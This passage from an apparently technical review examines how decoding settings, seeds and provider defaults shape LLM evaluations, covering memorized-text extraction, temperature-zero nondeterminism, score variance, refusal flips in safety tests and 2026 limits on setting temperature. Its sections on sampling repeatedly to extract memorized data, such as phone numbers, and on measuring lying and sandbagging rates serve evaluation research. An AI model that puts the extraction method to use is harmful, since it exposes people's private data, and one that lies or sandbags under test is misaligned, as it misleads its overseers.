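In one example, Pythia-12B, an open model, had to continue a passage from its training data. Each of the first 36 correct tokens ranked first, but the 37th ranked second, so greedy decoding chose a different token and its output never returned to the passage. Every later token of the passage ranked first when the correct tokens preceded it. With top-k sampling at k = 40 and T = 1, the model reproduced all 50 tokens 16.2% of the time, so 14 attempts would give a 90% chance of reproducing them at least once. The real passage was also more probable as a whole than the greedy output, as the right answer was in the three-branch example.

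On 10,000 passages from Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% with Pythia-2.8B and 3.07% with Pythia-12B. Top-k sampling extracted at most 9.04% and 16.07%, respectively. These maximums are below 100% only because top-k sampling excludes any passage containing a token that isn't among the 40 most likely at its position. Without this truncation, every passage could be extracted given enough attempts.

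For a small number of attempts, the greedy rate can be too high. Pythia-2.8B needed more than 17 samples per passage before the share with an even chance of extraction reached the greedy rate. A user who asks once or twice will therefore see less memorized text than a greedy test suggests, while a persistent attacker will see more. Hayes and colleagues point out that an attacker can often check phone and credit card numbers elsewhere, so one success among many failures is enough. (This is less true of the bus route, since someone who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which of the 64 outputs was right.)

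The ranking of models, unlike the ranking of unlearning methods, could reverse between greedy decoding and sampling. Pythia-1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo-1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data. Under sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate for every number of attempts.

### Can't a model produce anything eventually?

The objection that pass@k counts lucky samples as successes applies here too, since a model can generate even text it has never seen if sampled enough times. To account for this, researchers measure how easily the model produces comparable text that was not in its training data.

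Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from a spam collection that Pythia-2.8B had not seen. After 500,000 attempts per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the Enron emails. Some of this gap could come from differences between spam and office emails that make one easier to predict than the other.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, turned this check into a formal test. The tester collects N unseen passages that match the candidate in source, format and length, and scores them all in the same way, for example by the probability of the exact continuation. The p-value is

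(1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, the p-value is 0.001. This guarantee depends on how well the unseen passages match the tested one, and a high p-value doesn't show that the model hasn't memorized the passage.

Testing a model on passages it never saw shows that a greedy match can be weak evidence of memorization. When OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, continued Wikipedia passages, greedy decoding reproduced the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the passages from its training data and about 1.8% of comparable unseen passages. Roughly 24% of the apparent extractions were therefore just predictable text. Finding a special prompt that makes a model produce a text is no more reliable as evidence. Cooper and colleagues found one that made Llama 2 13B produce a famous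 quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but they also found one for a remark that a basketball player made long after the model was trained.

For longer passages, the baseline is extremely low. With Llama 3.1 70B and 50-token continuations from books, general predictability could not explain probabilities above a threshold that ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. A passage that appears once in 1,000 samples has a probability at least 10¹⁸ times higher than this threshold. A passage with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ would also count as memorized, but nobody could draw enough samples to see it. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable" for memorized passages that are almost certain to appear within a realistic number of attempts.

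This answers the objection well for long, exact passages, but not for every result on short answers such as 669, where a fact the model never saw can be easy to guess. For short answers, the retrained model is the baseline, and only leakage above its level is evidence that something survived unlearning.

### When does a model contain a copy?

The difference between memorized and extractable text now matters in copyright law. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats successful extraction as evidence that the text is inside the model. In its most extreme case, Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the 304-page *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short prompt taken from the book's opening. The researchers used beam search, which involves no random draws, so the result was repeatable. The same procedure produced no near-exact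 text from Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*, although it was also in the training data.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, ask whether such a model is legally a copy of the books. Both worked on the study of books, and Lemley has represented AI companies in copyright cases. US law requires a copy to be "fixed", or stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce the work for more than a moment. If a model contains a fixed copy, making or distributing the model could infringe copyright even if nobody prompts it for the text, although a defence such as fair use might still apply. This would most affect developers who release their models for download.

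Lemley and Cooper tentatively conclude that whether a model contains a copy of a work depends on how easy the work is to extract. They think a court would probably find a copy of *Harry Potter* in Llama 3.1 70B, but not of *Sandman Slim*. Works that appear only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts are the hard cases. If a model produces a book's text once in 1,000 attempts, it seems odd to say that it stores that text but not the other 999 outputs. But the matching output may be far more likely than any of the others, with a probability of one in 1,000 rather than one in 100 million. Lemley and Cooper lean towards finding no copy in such cases, even though a computer scientist would call the text memorized.

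The number of attempts needed to extract a passage depends on the decoding rule. Suppose each of a passage's 50 tokens has a probability of 0.87 and a single alternative has the remaining 0.13. At T = 1, the model reproduces the passage about once in 1,000 samples (0.87⁵⁰). At T = 0.5, each token's probability rises to 0.978, and the passage appears in about a third of samples. Greedy decoding produces it every time. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that a deterministic search can reliably return a passage with a one-in-1,000 probability if the alternatives are even less likely. A legal test based on ease of extraction would therefore have to specify which decoding methods count. Otherwise, the same weights could be judged to contain a copy under one setting but not under another.

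Courts have not settled whether a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, a decision now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on different evidence. US courts have not yet decided the question.

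## Repeatability: seeds, temperature zero and error bars

A test is repeatable if running it again gives the same result, and representative if the result reflects what the model usually does. Testers often choose greedy decoding to make a test repeatable, but the result may not be representative. On the three-branch question, greedy decoding always gives the same wrong answer, although 31.5% of samples at T = 1 are right. Fixing the seed has a similar drawback, since the sample it repeats may be unusual.

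A greedy test reflects what customers get if a company runs its model at temperature zero, but at T = 1 they may rarely see the greedy answer. Greedy decoding is also often not repeatable in practice.

### Why temperature zero can give different texts

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which measured repeatability directly. The company's researchers gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

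The cause is rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

Thinking Machines found that outputs at temperature zero vary mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests that a server processes together. The software chooses the order in which it adds numbers to suit the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. Another common explanation is that the parallel parts of a GPU, the type of chip that runs most models, finish in an unpredictable order, but repeating the same calculation on the same inputs gives exactly the same result. When the researchers switched to code that keeps the same order of addition for every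 batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. This code was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate test with a smaller model.

Such small errors matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) ran a small Qwen model on the same texts one at a time and in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 positions, or 0.19%. In every case, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, so the leading token was at most about 5% more probable than the runner-up. Running each text alone a second time changed nothing.

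If each token had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, about 43% of 300-token answers would contain at least one change, and everything after it could differ. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the model's answers differed between the two batch sizes. Extra training to make near-ties rarer reduced this to 38.1%, but also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points.

Numerical precision made a large difference. In another comparison of 32,640 positions, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty counted 320 changes with bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, 45 with the more precise float16 and none with 32-bit numbers. Text length also mattered, since for one model the batch size had an effect on texts of 256 tokens but none on texts of 512. A tester who checked only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model's outputs were repeatable.

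Software updates can have the same effect as a change of batch. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, changed only the attention backend, the code that runs one of a model's main calculations. The greedy output changed on 52% to 55% of GSM8K prompts for Qwen3-8B, 43% for Mistral-7B and 39% for Llama-3.1-8B. Reruns with the same backend differed on fewer than 1% of prompts. Users of a commercial service may not know when the provider makes such a change.

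### When different texts lead to different scores

Two differently worded answers can both be right, so a tester who needs a stable score doesn't necessarily need identical texts. In one of Verma's comparisons, switching the backend changed 55% of the texts, but accuracy was 90.2% with one backend and 92.6% with the other, a difference of six questions out of 256.

Long chains of thought and small tests make scores less stable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in bfloat16 had a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. If the model had a 0.5 chance of answering each problem correctly, the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, the maximum for 30 independent right-or-wrong answers. Twelve runs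 give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but greedy decoding clearly did not make this score repeatable.

The standard deviation was 4.6 points for another reasoning model and below 2 for two models without a reasoning stage. On the 500 problems of MATH500, it was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models, so the size of the test mattered at least as much as the type of model. The variation on AIME 2024 disappeared with 32-bit numbers. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend either a single greedy run with 32-bit calculations or several sampled runs with error bars.

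Results also vary at temperature zero in more complicated systems. *ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies and 12 models on six tasks, running each configuration 30 times. Some strategies generate several solutions, score them and develop the best ones further. For a subset of strategies and tasks, scores varied about as much at T = 0 as at T = 0.7.

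Potatmitis and colleagues conclude that temperature does not explain the instability. Their result shows that removing random token choices is not enough to stabilise these systems, but those choices could still cause much of the variation at T = 0.7. Some strategies also include other random steps, which remain random at a temperature of zero.

### One seed can change the ranking

When testers do sample, a single run can be misleading. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics tests in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025). They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds. Scores varied most on AIME 2024 and on AMC 2023, which has 40 problems.

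The upper figure is probably the range from the lowest to the highest score, because 15 points is well above 9.1, the maximum standard deviation for 30 independent answers. In the paper's later table of results from ten seeds, the standard deviations reach 8.9 points on AIME 2024 and 9.0 on AMC 2023. Even the lower figures exceed many published improvements.

Several of those improvements disappeared on retesting. The Open-RS paper had reported gains of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning. Over ten seeds, Open-RS1 averaged 28.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model it started from. DeepScaleR, which started from the same model, averaged 37.0%. Its 8.3-point lead over the starting model is about three times the standard error of the difference between the two averages. If each model were run only once, DeepScaleR would still score below the starting model about 15% of the time.

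Potatmitis and colleagues found similar odds. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the leading strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs, and in a separate comparison of models, the leader won 88%. The variation seems to come mainly from individual answers, since effects shared by a whole run accounted for only about 1% of the variance in individual results.

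Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that higher temperatures tended to raise accuracy but made it vary more between seeds. They recommend using at least ten seeds for small tests and tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model. Tuning can help treat each model fairly, but if a tester tries 11 temperatures on 30 problems, the best score may be due to chance. The tester should choose the settings on one set of questions and report the score on another.

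### Refusals that change between runs

Safety tests often use one response to decide whether a model refuses a harmful request. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. On average, the five labels were not all the same for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

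These flip rates depend on the number of samples. If a model gives an unusual response to a request 5% of the time, five samples have a 23% chance of showing a flip and 20 samples have a 64% chance. Flip rates from studies with different numbers of seeds are therefore not comparable.

Some flips at T = 0 came from the judge, which sometimes gave different labels to identical responses. This explains at least nine of the 81 flips for Qwen2.5-7B. That model's five greedy responses were identical for only 17.6% of requests, but the label stayed the same for about 91%. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, so its decoding settings affected the verdict too.

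Larsen estimates that using a single response would misclassify about 7.6% of requests, meaning that the response's label differs from the most common one. This figure is for Llama-3.1-8B alone and pools all four temperatures. The error was 1.3% with greedy decoding and 9.7% at T = 1. Both are probably too low, because the single response was one of the five that determined the most common label.

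Larsen concludes that one sample is enough with greedy decoding. That is reasonable for a service that runs at temperature zero, but Larsen compared greedy responses only with each other, so the result doesn't show that they are a good guide to behaviour at T = 1. For safety, the compliance rate is more useful than the most common label, because a model that complies with a dangerous request in two of five samples is labelled as refusing it. Similarly, a model that usually recommends honesty may recommend deception on another draw.

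### The variance of an average score

Suppose a test has n questions, and the model answers question i correctly with probability pᵢ. A tester draws K independent samples per question and averages the results. The uncertainty in that average builds up as follows:

1. One answer scores 1 or 0, so its variance is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).
2. Averaging K answers to the same question divides this by K.
3. Averaging over the n questions gives a variance of (1/n²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K. This is how much the score varies if the tester reruns the same questions.
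4. Another set of n questions from the same source would be slightly easier or harder. This adds Var(p)/n, where Var(p) measures how much the probabilities differ between questions.

For questions drawn at random from a large pool, the total is

Var(score) = (1/n) × ( Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)] / K )

where E is the average over the pool. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise. Rerunning a test reveals only the prediction noise, so a score that is identical in every run can still be a poor estimate of the model's general ability.

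Drawing more samples per question reduces only the prediction noise, while adding questions also reduces the noise from the choice of questions. If a tester can collect 1,000 answers, 1,000 questions with one answer each will give a more precise score than 100 questions with ten answers each. Resampling is most useful when no more good questions are available.

At K = 1, the two parts add up to m(1 − m)/n at any temperature, where m is the model's average accuracy. Greedy decoding turns every pᵢ into 0 or 1, which removes the prediction noise but increases the data noise. The total changes only if m changes.

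Wang observed a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. Prediction noise was larger than data noise at T = 0.8 and smaller at T = 0.2, while total noise stayed about the same. Wang measured the noise in the difference between two models' scores, which also depends on whether the models tend to miss the same questions, so the single-model formula explains only part of the result.

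### Should a tester lower the temperature or draw more samples?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to reduce noise by drawing more samples rather than by lowering the temperature, unless they want to study the model at the lower temperature.

A two-question test shows when this advice works. Suppose that at T = 1 the model answers question A correctly with probability 0.6 and question B with probability 0.3, and that each question has only one wrong answer. The model's expected accuracy at T = 1 is 45%. Greedy decoding always gets A right and B wrong, so it scores 50% every time, 5 points above the expected accuracy.

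Scores from one sample per question average out to the true value over many runs, but their standard deviation is 33.5 points. The tester needs 45 samples per question to reduce it to 5 points. On a test this small, greedy decoding gets close to 45% with less computation, but this is partly luck. If B's probability were also 0.6, the true average would be 60% and greedy decoding would score 100%. That 40-point error would be larger than the standard deviation with one sample per question, which would be 34.6 points.

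Larger tests favour Miller's advice, because random errors average out over many questions and the greedy error may not. The table assumes a test of 100 questions drawn from a pool in which half are like A and half are like B:

| Protocol | Expected score | Standard deviation on the same questions | Standard deviation with new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 50% | 0 points | 5.0 points |
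| One sample, T = 1 | 45% | 4.7 points | 5.0 points |
| Ten samples, T = 1 | 45% | 1.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 samples, T = 1 | 45% | 0.5 points | 1.6 points |

The greedy score doesn't change on a rerun, but it estimates performance on new questions no more precisely than a single random sample per question does, and it is 5 points too high. Ten samples per question remove most of the noise from random decoding. The next 90 help much less because the differences between questions remain.

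In Miller's example with a wider range of questions, the probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Taking four samples per question halves the variance of a single-sample score, and no number of samples can reduce it by more than two thirds. Greedy decoding triples the variance that resampling can't remove. If the probabilities instead run from one third to 1, greedy decoding also raises the expected score from 67% to 75%.

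When the answer is a single token and the model doesn't reason first, a tester can avoid sampling. The probability the model assigns to the right token is the expected score, so using it as the score removes the prediction noise without extra computation. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the tester has to draw samples.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the noise further, because a question that is hard for one is often hard for the other. Without this pairing, and with one answer per question, Wang estimates that typical models must differ by about 12 points on the 164 problems of HumanEval for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the questions and averaging many answers lowers this to 2 to 4 points.

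### Error bars on small tests

The usual 95% error bar is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results approximately follow a normal distribution. Wang cites a warning by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) that the method works poorly with fewer than a few hundred questions, but adds that at 100 questions the errors are substantial only for extreme results.

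A model that gets 29 questions right on a 30-question test scores 96.7%, and the usual formula gives a range from 90% to 103%. If the model gets all 30 right, the estimated standard error is zero and the formula implies certainty. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, gives a more sensible range of 83% to 99% for 29 out of 30.

Another mistake is to count repeated answers as extra questions. Suppose a tester draws 64 samples for each of 30 questions and treats them as 1,920 independent results. With an average score of 50%, the standard error appears to be 1.1 percentage points. But there are only 30 questions, and if their probabilities of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct standard error is about 5.4 points. Miller recommends averaging the samples for each question first and computing the standard error from those averages.

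Related questions cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

### When a rare behaviour never appears

Average scores give little information about rare behaviour. If a model lies in 1% of its answers to a prompt, the chance that 20 samples contain no lie is 0.99²⁰, or 82%. A tester would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one lie.

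The same arithmetic gives the upper limit used earlier for unlearning tests with no leaks. If the true rate is p, the chance of no cases in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n for large n.

| Samples with no cases | Exact 95% upper limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
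| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Twenty samples without a lie are therefore consistent with a model that lies in one answer out of eight. Even 300 such samples are consistent with a rate just under 1%, or nearly 10,000 lies in a million answers.

The samples have to be independent, so 300 greedy runs of one prompt don't count as 300 samples. If you take one sample from each of 300 prompts and none contains a lie, the average rate of lying across similar prompts is probably below 1%, but the upper limit for each individual prompt is still 95%.

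The limit also applies only to the decoding settings used in the test. As the sandbagging example showed, a lower temperature can make a rare answer almost disappear, so 300 clean samples at T = 0.5 set no limit for users who run the model at T = 1.

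## Settings that testers cannot see or choose

Limits like these are useful only if the tester knows which settings produced the samples. Often nobody chose those settings. If a script doesn't specify a temperature, the software that runs the model supplies one, and defaults differ between programs. Open models often come with a file of recommended settings, which some programs load automatically, so the same script can run two models at different temperatures. Companies that host models also have their own defaults.

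### When the paper and the script disagree

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, September 2026) audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. It compared each benchmark's documentation with its released code on nine points, including the prompt, the decoding settings and the scoring rule. Of the 72 combinations of benchmark and point, 28 were documented and matched the code. The documentation left out 36, and the other eight were contradictory or had no working code behind them.

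Decoding settings matched for three of the eight benchmarks, and two benchmarks specified none. The paper for the SECURE benchmark gives a temperature of 0.7, but the developers released no code that applies it. RedSage-Bench has two example scripts with different temperatures.

The paper for the remaining benchmark, CyberMetric, specifies sampling at T = 1 with top-p at 0.9 and top-k at 50. The benchmark's script sets none of these, and Berriche and colleagues found that it effectively runs greedy decoding. They tested both configurations on 500 questions. One small cybersecurity model, Llama-Primus-Merged, scored 17.2% with one and 57.2% with the other. Between the two runs, 274 answers changed between right and wrong. The scores differ by 200 questions, so 237 answers must have changed in one direction and 37 in the other.

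Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whether the model gave its answer in the required format, so the gap is weak evidence of what the model knows about cybersecurity. The effect appeared in only one of the ten models. The researchers didn't repeat the runs, so some of the 274 changes may be ordinary sampling variation, but such variation could not produce a 40-point gap on 500 questions.

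The original CyberMetric results may not have come from greedy decoding. The script was written for a hosted chat service, whose default decoding settings may differ from those of the software the auditors used to run the open models. The same code could therefore have used sampling when the original researchers ran it and greedy decoding when someone else did.

### Software that adds or drops a setting

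Applications can also send settings that their users never see or choose, as two error reports revealed. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, the makers of the code editor Cursor acknowledged that it was still sending a temperature to Claude Opus 4.7, which no longer accepted one. In *Claude newer models throw error when using temperature and top_p*, lbesenyei, a user of the website software Drupal, reported a similar error after running prompts without specifying either setting.

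A setting that a tester chooses can also have no effect. After an update to a TanStack library that connects applications to models, a temperature written in the old place is ignored when the program runs. The library's type checker flags the mistake, but a developer who doesn't use it may not notice. LiteLLM, a program that translates requests for different providers, identified one line of OpenAI reasoning models by names beginning with "gpt-5", so it needed an update to handle the settings of GPT-6 Astra correctly. Two testers who run the same script with different versions of such software may therefore send different requests.

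### What the providers changed in 2026

In 2026, the main providers took away much of the control testers had over decoding. Some OpenAI reasoning models already accepted only a temperature of 1 in 2025. Anthropic followed with Claude Opus 4.7, launched on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer's summary of Anthropic's instructions, reports that any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k value returns an error.

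AWS's *Claude Fable 5* gives the exact limits on decoding settings for that model, which launched in June. If set, temperature must be 1 and top-p must be at least 0.99 but below 1. The model doesn't support top-k. These limits rule out greedy decoding and allow almost no truncation.

For the first Gemini 3 models, Google advised developers to keep the temperature at 1 and warned that lower values could cause loops or worse results on difficult problems. In July 2026, it released Gemini 3.6 Flash. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores custom values for temperature, top-p and top-k, and returns an error for custom values of two repetition penalties. The listed defaults are temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64.

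Google applies the change to all later Gemini releases and says future generations will return an error instead of ignoring the settings. The table shows the status of these settings in recent models, based on Google's notice, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*.

| Models | What happens to a custom temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Some values return an error; Anthropic says to leave it out |
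| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Supported only when reasoning effort is "none" |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored |
| Later Gemini models | Ignored, or an error in future generations |

OpenAI's guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. It also tells developers to stop requesting token probabilities whenever reasoning is on. This rules out methods that score answers by their probability, including the external scores in *Inside-Out* and some versions of semantic entropy. Testers can still estimate how often the model gives each answer, but only by sampling.

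Testers can still set the effort level, though its default also varies by model. A request that doesn't specify effort runs at "high" on Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.2 but at "medium" on Opus 5.5. A tester who changes only the model name may therefore change the amount of reasoning as well.

### A temperature of zero that never applied

A tester who sees an error at least knows that something is wrong, provided the script stops. Berriche and colleagues describe a script that kept running after errors. It limited GPT-5.4's answers to five tokens, but the provider required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scoring program then treated the error messages as answers and occasionally found a matching letter in them. The model scored 0.3%, compared with 81.4% with a higher limit. A rejected temperature setting could cause the same kind of false failure.

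Testers may not notice when a service ignores a setting without returning an error. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to models from many companies, says that it ignores temperature, top-p and top-k for Claude Opus 4.7 and that the request still succeeds. It treats Claude Sonnet 5 the same way. A script that sets temperature to 0 will therefore run without an error, and the tester may publish a setting that had no effect.

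Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of its two effort settings on Claude 4.6 and newer models. A tester who used that setting to compare low and high effort would have run the same configuration both times.

Decoding settings can also change when a tester leaves the script alone. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. In an earlier forum thread, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, a user reported that the settings for 3.5 Flash could still be changed through the programming interface. If so, an old script that requests 3.5 Flash at temperature 0 now gets a different model and different decoding.

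This could affect a verdict about lying. In the earlier example, a model always makes the same false statement under pressure. Suppose the tester asks the three neutral questions at temperature 0. If the service applies that setting, the tester records a lie every time, but if it uses Gemini 3.6 Flash's defaults instead, the lying rate falls to 51.2% and the honesty score rises from 0 to about 49%. A tester comparing an old model with a new one could therefore report a large improvement in honesty even though the two models behave identically.

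If a service ignores the temperature setting, a tester may also wrongly conclude that temperature doesn't matter. If the tester requests temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the service runs all three at T = 1, the scores will differ only by chance. This doesn't explain the stable Gemini 3 scores in *3DCodeBench* and *StepBench*, because the amount of reasoning or the number of unreadable answers did change with the temperature.

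### Checking the temperature from the answers

A tester can check whether a setting has any effect by using a permutation test, a standard statistical method that needs only the model's answers:

1. Find a question to which the model gives several different one-word answers at the default setting, and note the most common one.
2. Ask it n times at each of two requested temperatures, in random order, so that a change in the service during the test affects both groups equally.
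3. Calculate how much the share of the most common answer differs between the two groups.
4. Shuffle the temperature labels many times and recalculate the difference each time.
5. Count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. If this happens in fewer than 5% of shuffles, the setting probably has an effect.

The number of answers needed to detect a difference in temperature depends on how far apart the temperatures are. The table gives the approximate number needed for an 80% chance of detection. It assumes that the possible answers are the four tokens in Hydari and Iqbal's example, so the most common answer has a probability of 0.637 at T = 1.

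| Actual settings | Share of the most common answer | Answers needed at each setting |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 and greedy | 64% and 100% | 20 |
| T = 1 and T = 0.5 | 64% and 87% | 60 |
| T = 1 and T = 0.9 | 64% and 67% | 2,900 |

Ten answers are therefore enough to give useful evidence of whether a service ignored a temperature setting of 0, because at T = 1 they would all be the same only about 1% of the time. A few differing answers don't prove that the service ignored the setting, since hosted models can vary at temperature 0, though usually only when the top options are almost equally likely. Small changes in temperature are much harder to detect, and the test is useless on a question that the model answers the same way almost every time.

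If the answers do differ from those the tester collected a month ago, the cause may be a new model or a hidden instruction from the provider. For one-token answers without prior reasoning, the softmax formula offers a further check:

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / T

Changing the temperature multiplies this quantity by the same factor for every pair of answers. In the four-token example, lowering T from 1 to 0.5 doubles it from 1.15 to 2.3 for the first and second answers, and from 1.5 to 3.0 for the first and third. Switching to a different model would be unlikely to double both. Truncation removes some answers and leaves the quantity unchanged for pairs of the remaining ones. A top-p of 0.95 would remove the fourth answer, which has a probability of 1.9%. A tester would need to see about 155 answers without it to be 95% confident that its absence was not due to chance.

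The formula also implies that testers can't determine the temperature from answers alone, however many samples they collect. A model with logits twice as large gives each answer the same probability at T = 1 as the original model does at T = 0.5. Testers can only detect that the temperature has changed relative to a known reference. If the logits are secret, they have to rely on the provider's documentation to learn the temperature, and that documentation may not stay available. For example, a web address that names Opus 4.7 now leads to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*.

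The check on log-probabilities also fails when a model reasons before answering, because the answer's probability then combines many chains of thought. The permutation test still works in principle, but it can miss a change if it tracks only one answer. In the three-branch example, the right answer's share rises and then falls as the temperature drops, so two temperatures can give it the same share. Comparing the frequencies of all the answers would be safer.

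### Should providers fix the settings?

The best argument for fixed settings is that reasoning models can perform badly at other settings. The results for small and compressed models are consistent with Google's earlier warning about loops. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, since a temperature of zero did not visibly lower Gemini 3 Pro's success rate in *3DCodeBench*.

Fixed settings also make tests more representative. If customers can't change the temperature, a test at the default measures the decoding they get. A greedy score would measure a version of the product that nobody can use. This matters most for estimates of how often a model lies, refuses or makes mistakes in practice.

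One participant in the Gemini forum thread wanted the control for a different reason, arguing that long conversations need a lower temperature and top-p, but gave no measurements. Google suggests that developers who want more consistent answers write explicit rules in the system instruction, the text that tells a model how to behave. Such rules may make the answers more alike, but they also change the text that the model receives and therefore its logits, so testers can't use them to find out what the model would have done with the original text under greedy decoding.

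Outside testers can no longer use greedy decoding as a baseline or compare temperatures. They can still draw many samples at the default settings, which is enough to estimate average accuracy, pass@k or the rate of a behaviour. On Gemini 3 models, they have to send a separate request for each sample because Google no longer supports asking for several answers in one call.

Those samples don't generally reveal the greedy answer. On the three-branch question, for example, the most frequent answer is right but the greedy answer is wrong. A tester who could see every token could look for the most common first token, then the most common token after it, and so on, but the number of samples needed would grow quickly. This would be easier if the tester could supply the start of an answer and let the model continue, but Google and Anthropic have removed that option from their newest models too. If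 the chain of thought is hidden, the tester can't see most of the tokens the model chose.

Experiments on how decoding changes judgments of what a model knows will therefore depend increasingly on open models, where testers control every setting. The results may not apply to closed models with different training, and outside testers will have no direct way to check.

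## What an evaluation report should state

Testers who cannot choose the decoding settings can still record what they requested, what the service applied and how many answers they sampled. Official and academic guidance from 2025 and 2026 recommends recording much of this but seldom links the settings to the conclusion a tester wants to draw.

### What existing guidance asks for

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside testers, contains the fullest official advice on decoding. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies representing nine countries and the European Union. Under the guide, testers should "document and justify choices with regard to" temperature, top-p and top-k. They should also "report reasoning effort settings alongside results", name the provider and run several trials per question. They should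 state how they combined the trials, because that choice "affects what is being measured".

The guide covers automated tests of capability. It excludes the interpretation of results and tests of propensity, meaning how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It therefore does not cover tests for lying, which measure a propensity and badly need repeated samples.

The guide builds on AI 800-2, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's January 2026 notice announcing the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes it as preliminary practices for voluntary use. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results. A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, uses a statistical model to estimate accuracy and its uncertainty, and tests this approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks.

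In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's industry department (ISED) asks for the model version and any setting that could affect the results, "such as the temperature settings". It also asks for confidence intervals in almost all cases. Testers should make clear whether a score describes a single trial or a situation in which users ask the same thing hundreds of times in different ways.

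*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the main proposal for developers' own reports on dangerous capabilities, and was written for chemical and biological benchmarks. To meet its minimum standard, a report must "briefly describe sampling/generation strategies", such as taking the best of several answers. Only full credit requires "sampling parameters (e.g. temperature)" and token limits, so a developer can meet the minimum without stating a temperature. The minimum does include some measure of uncertainty, but the number of evaluation runs is required only for full credit.

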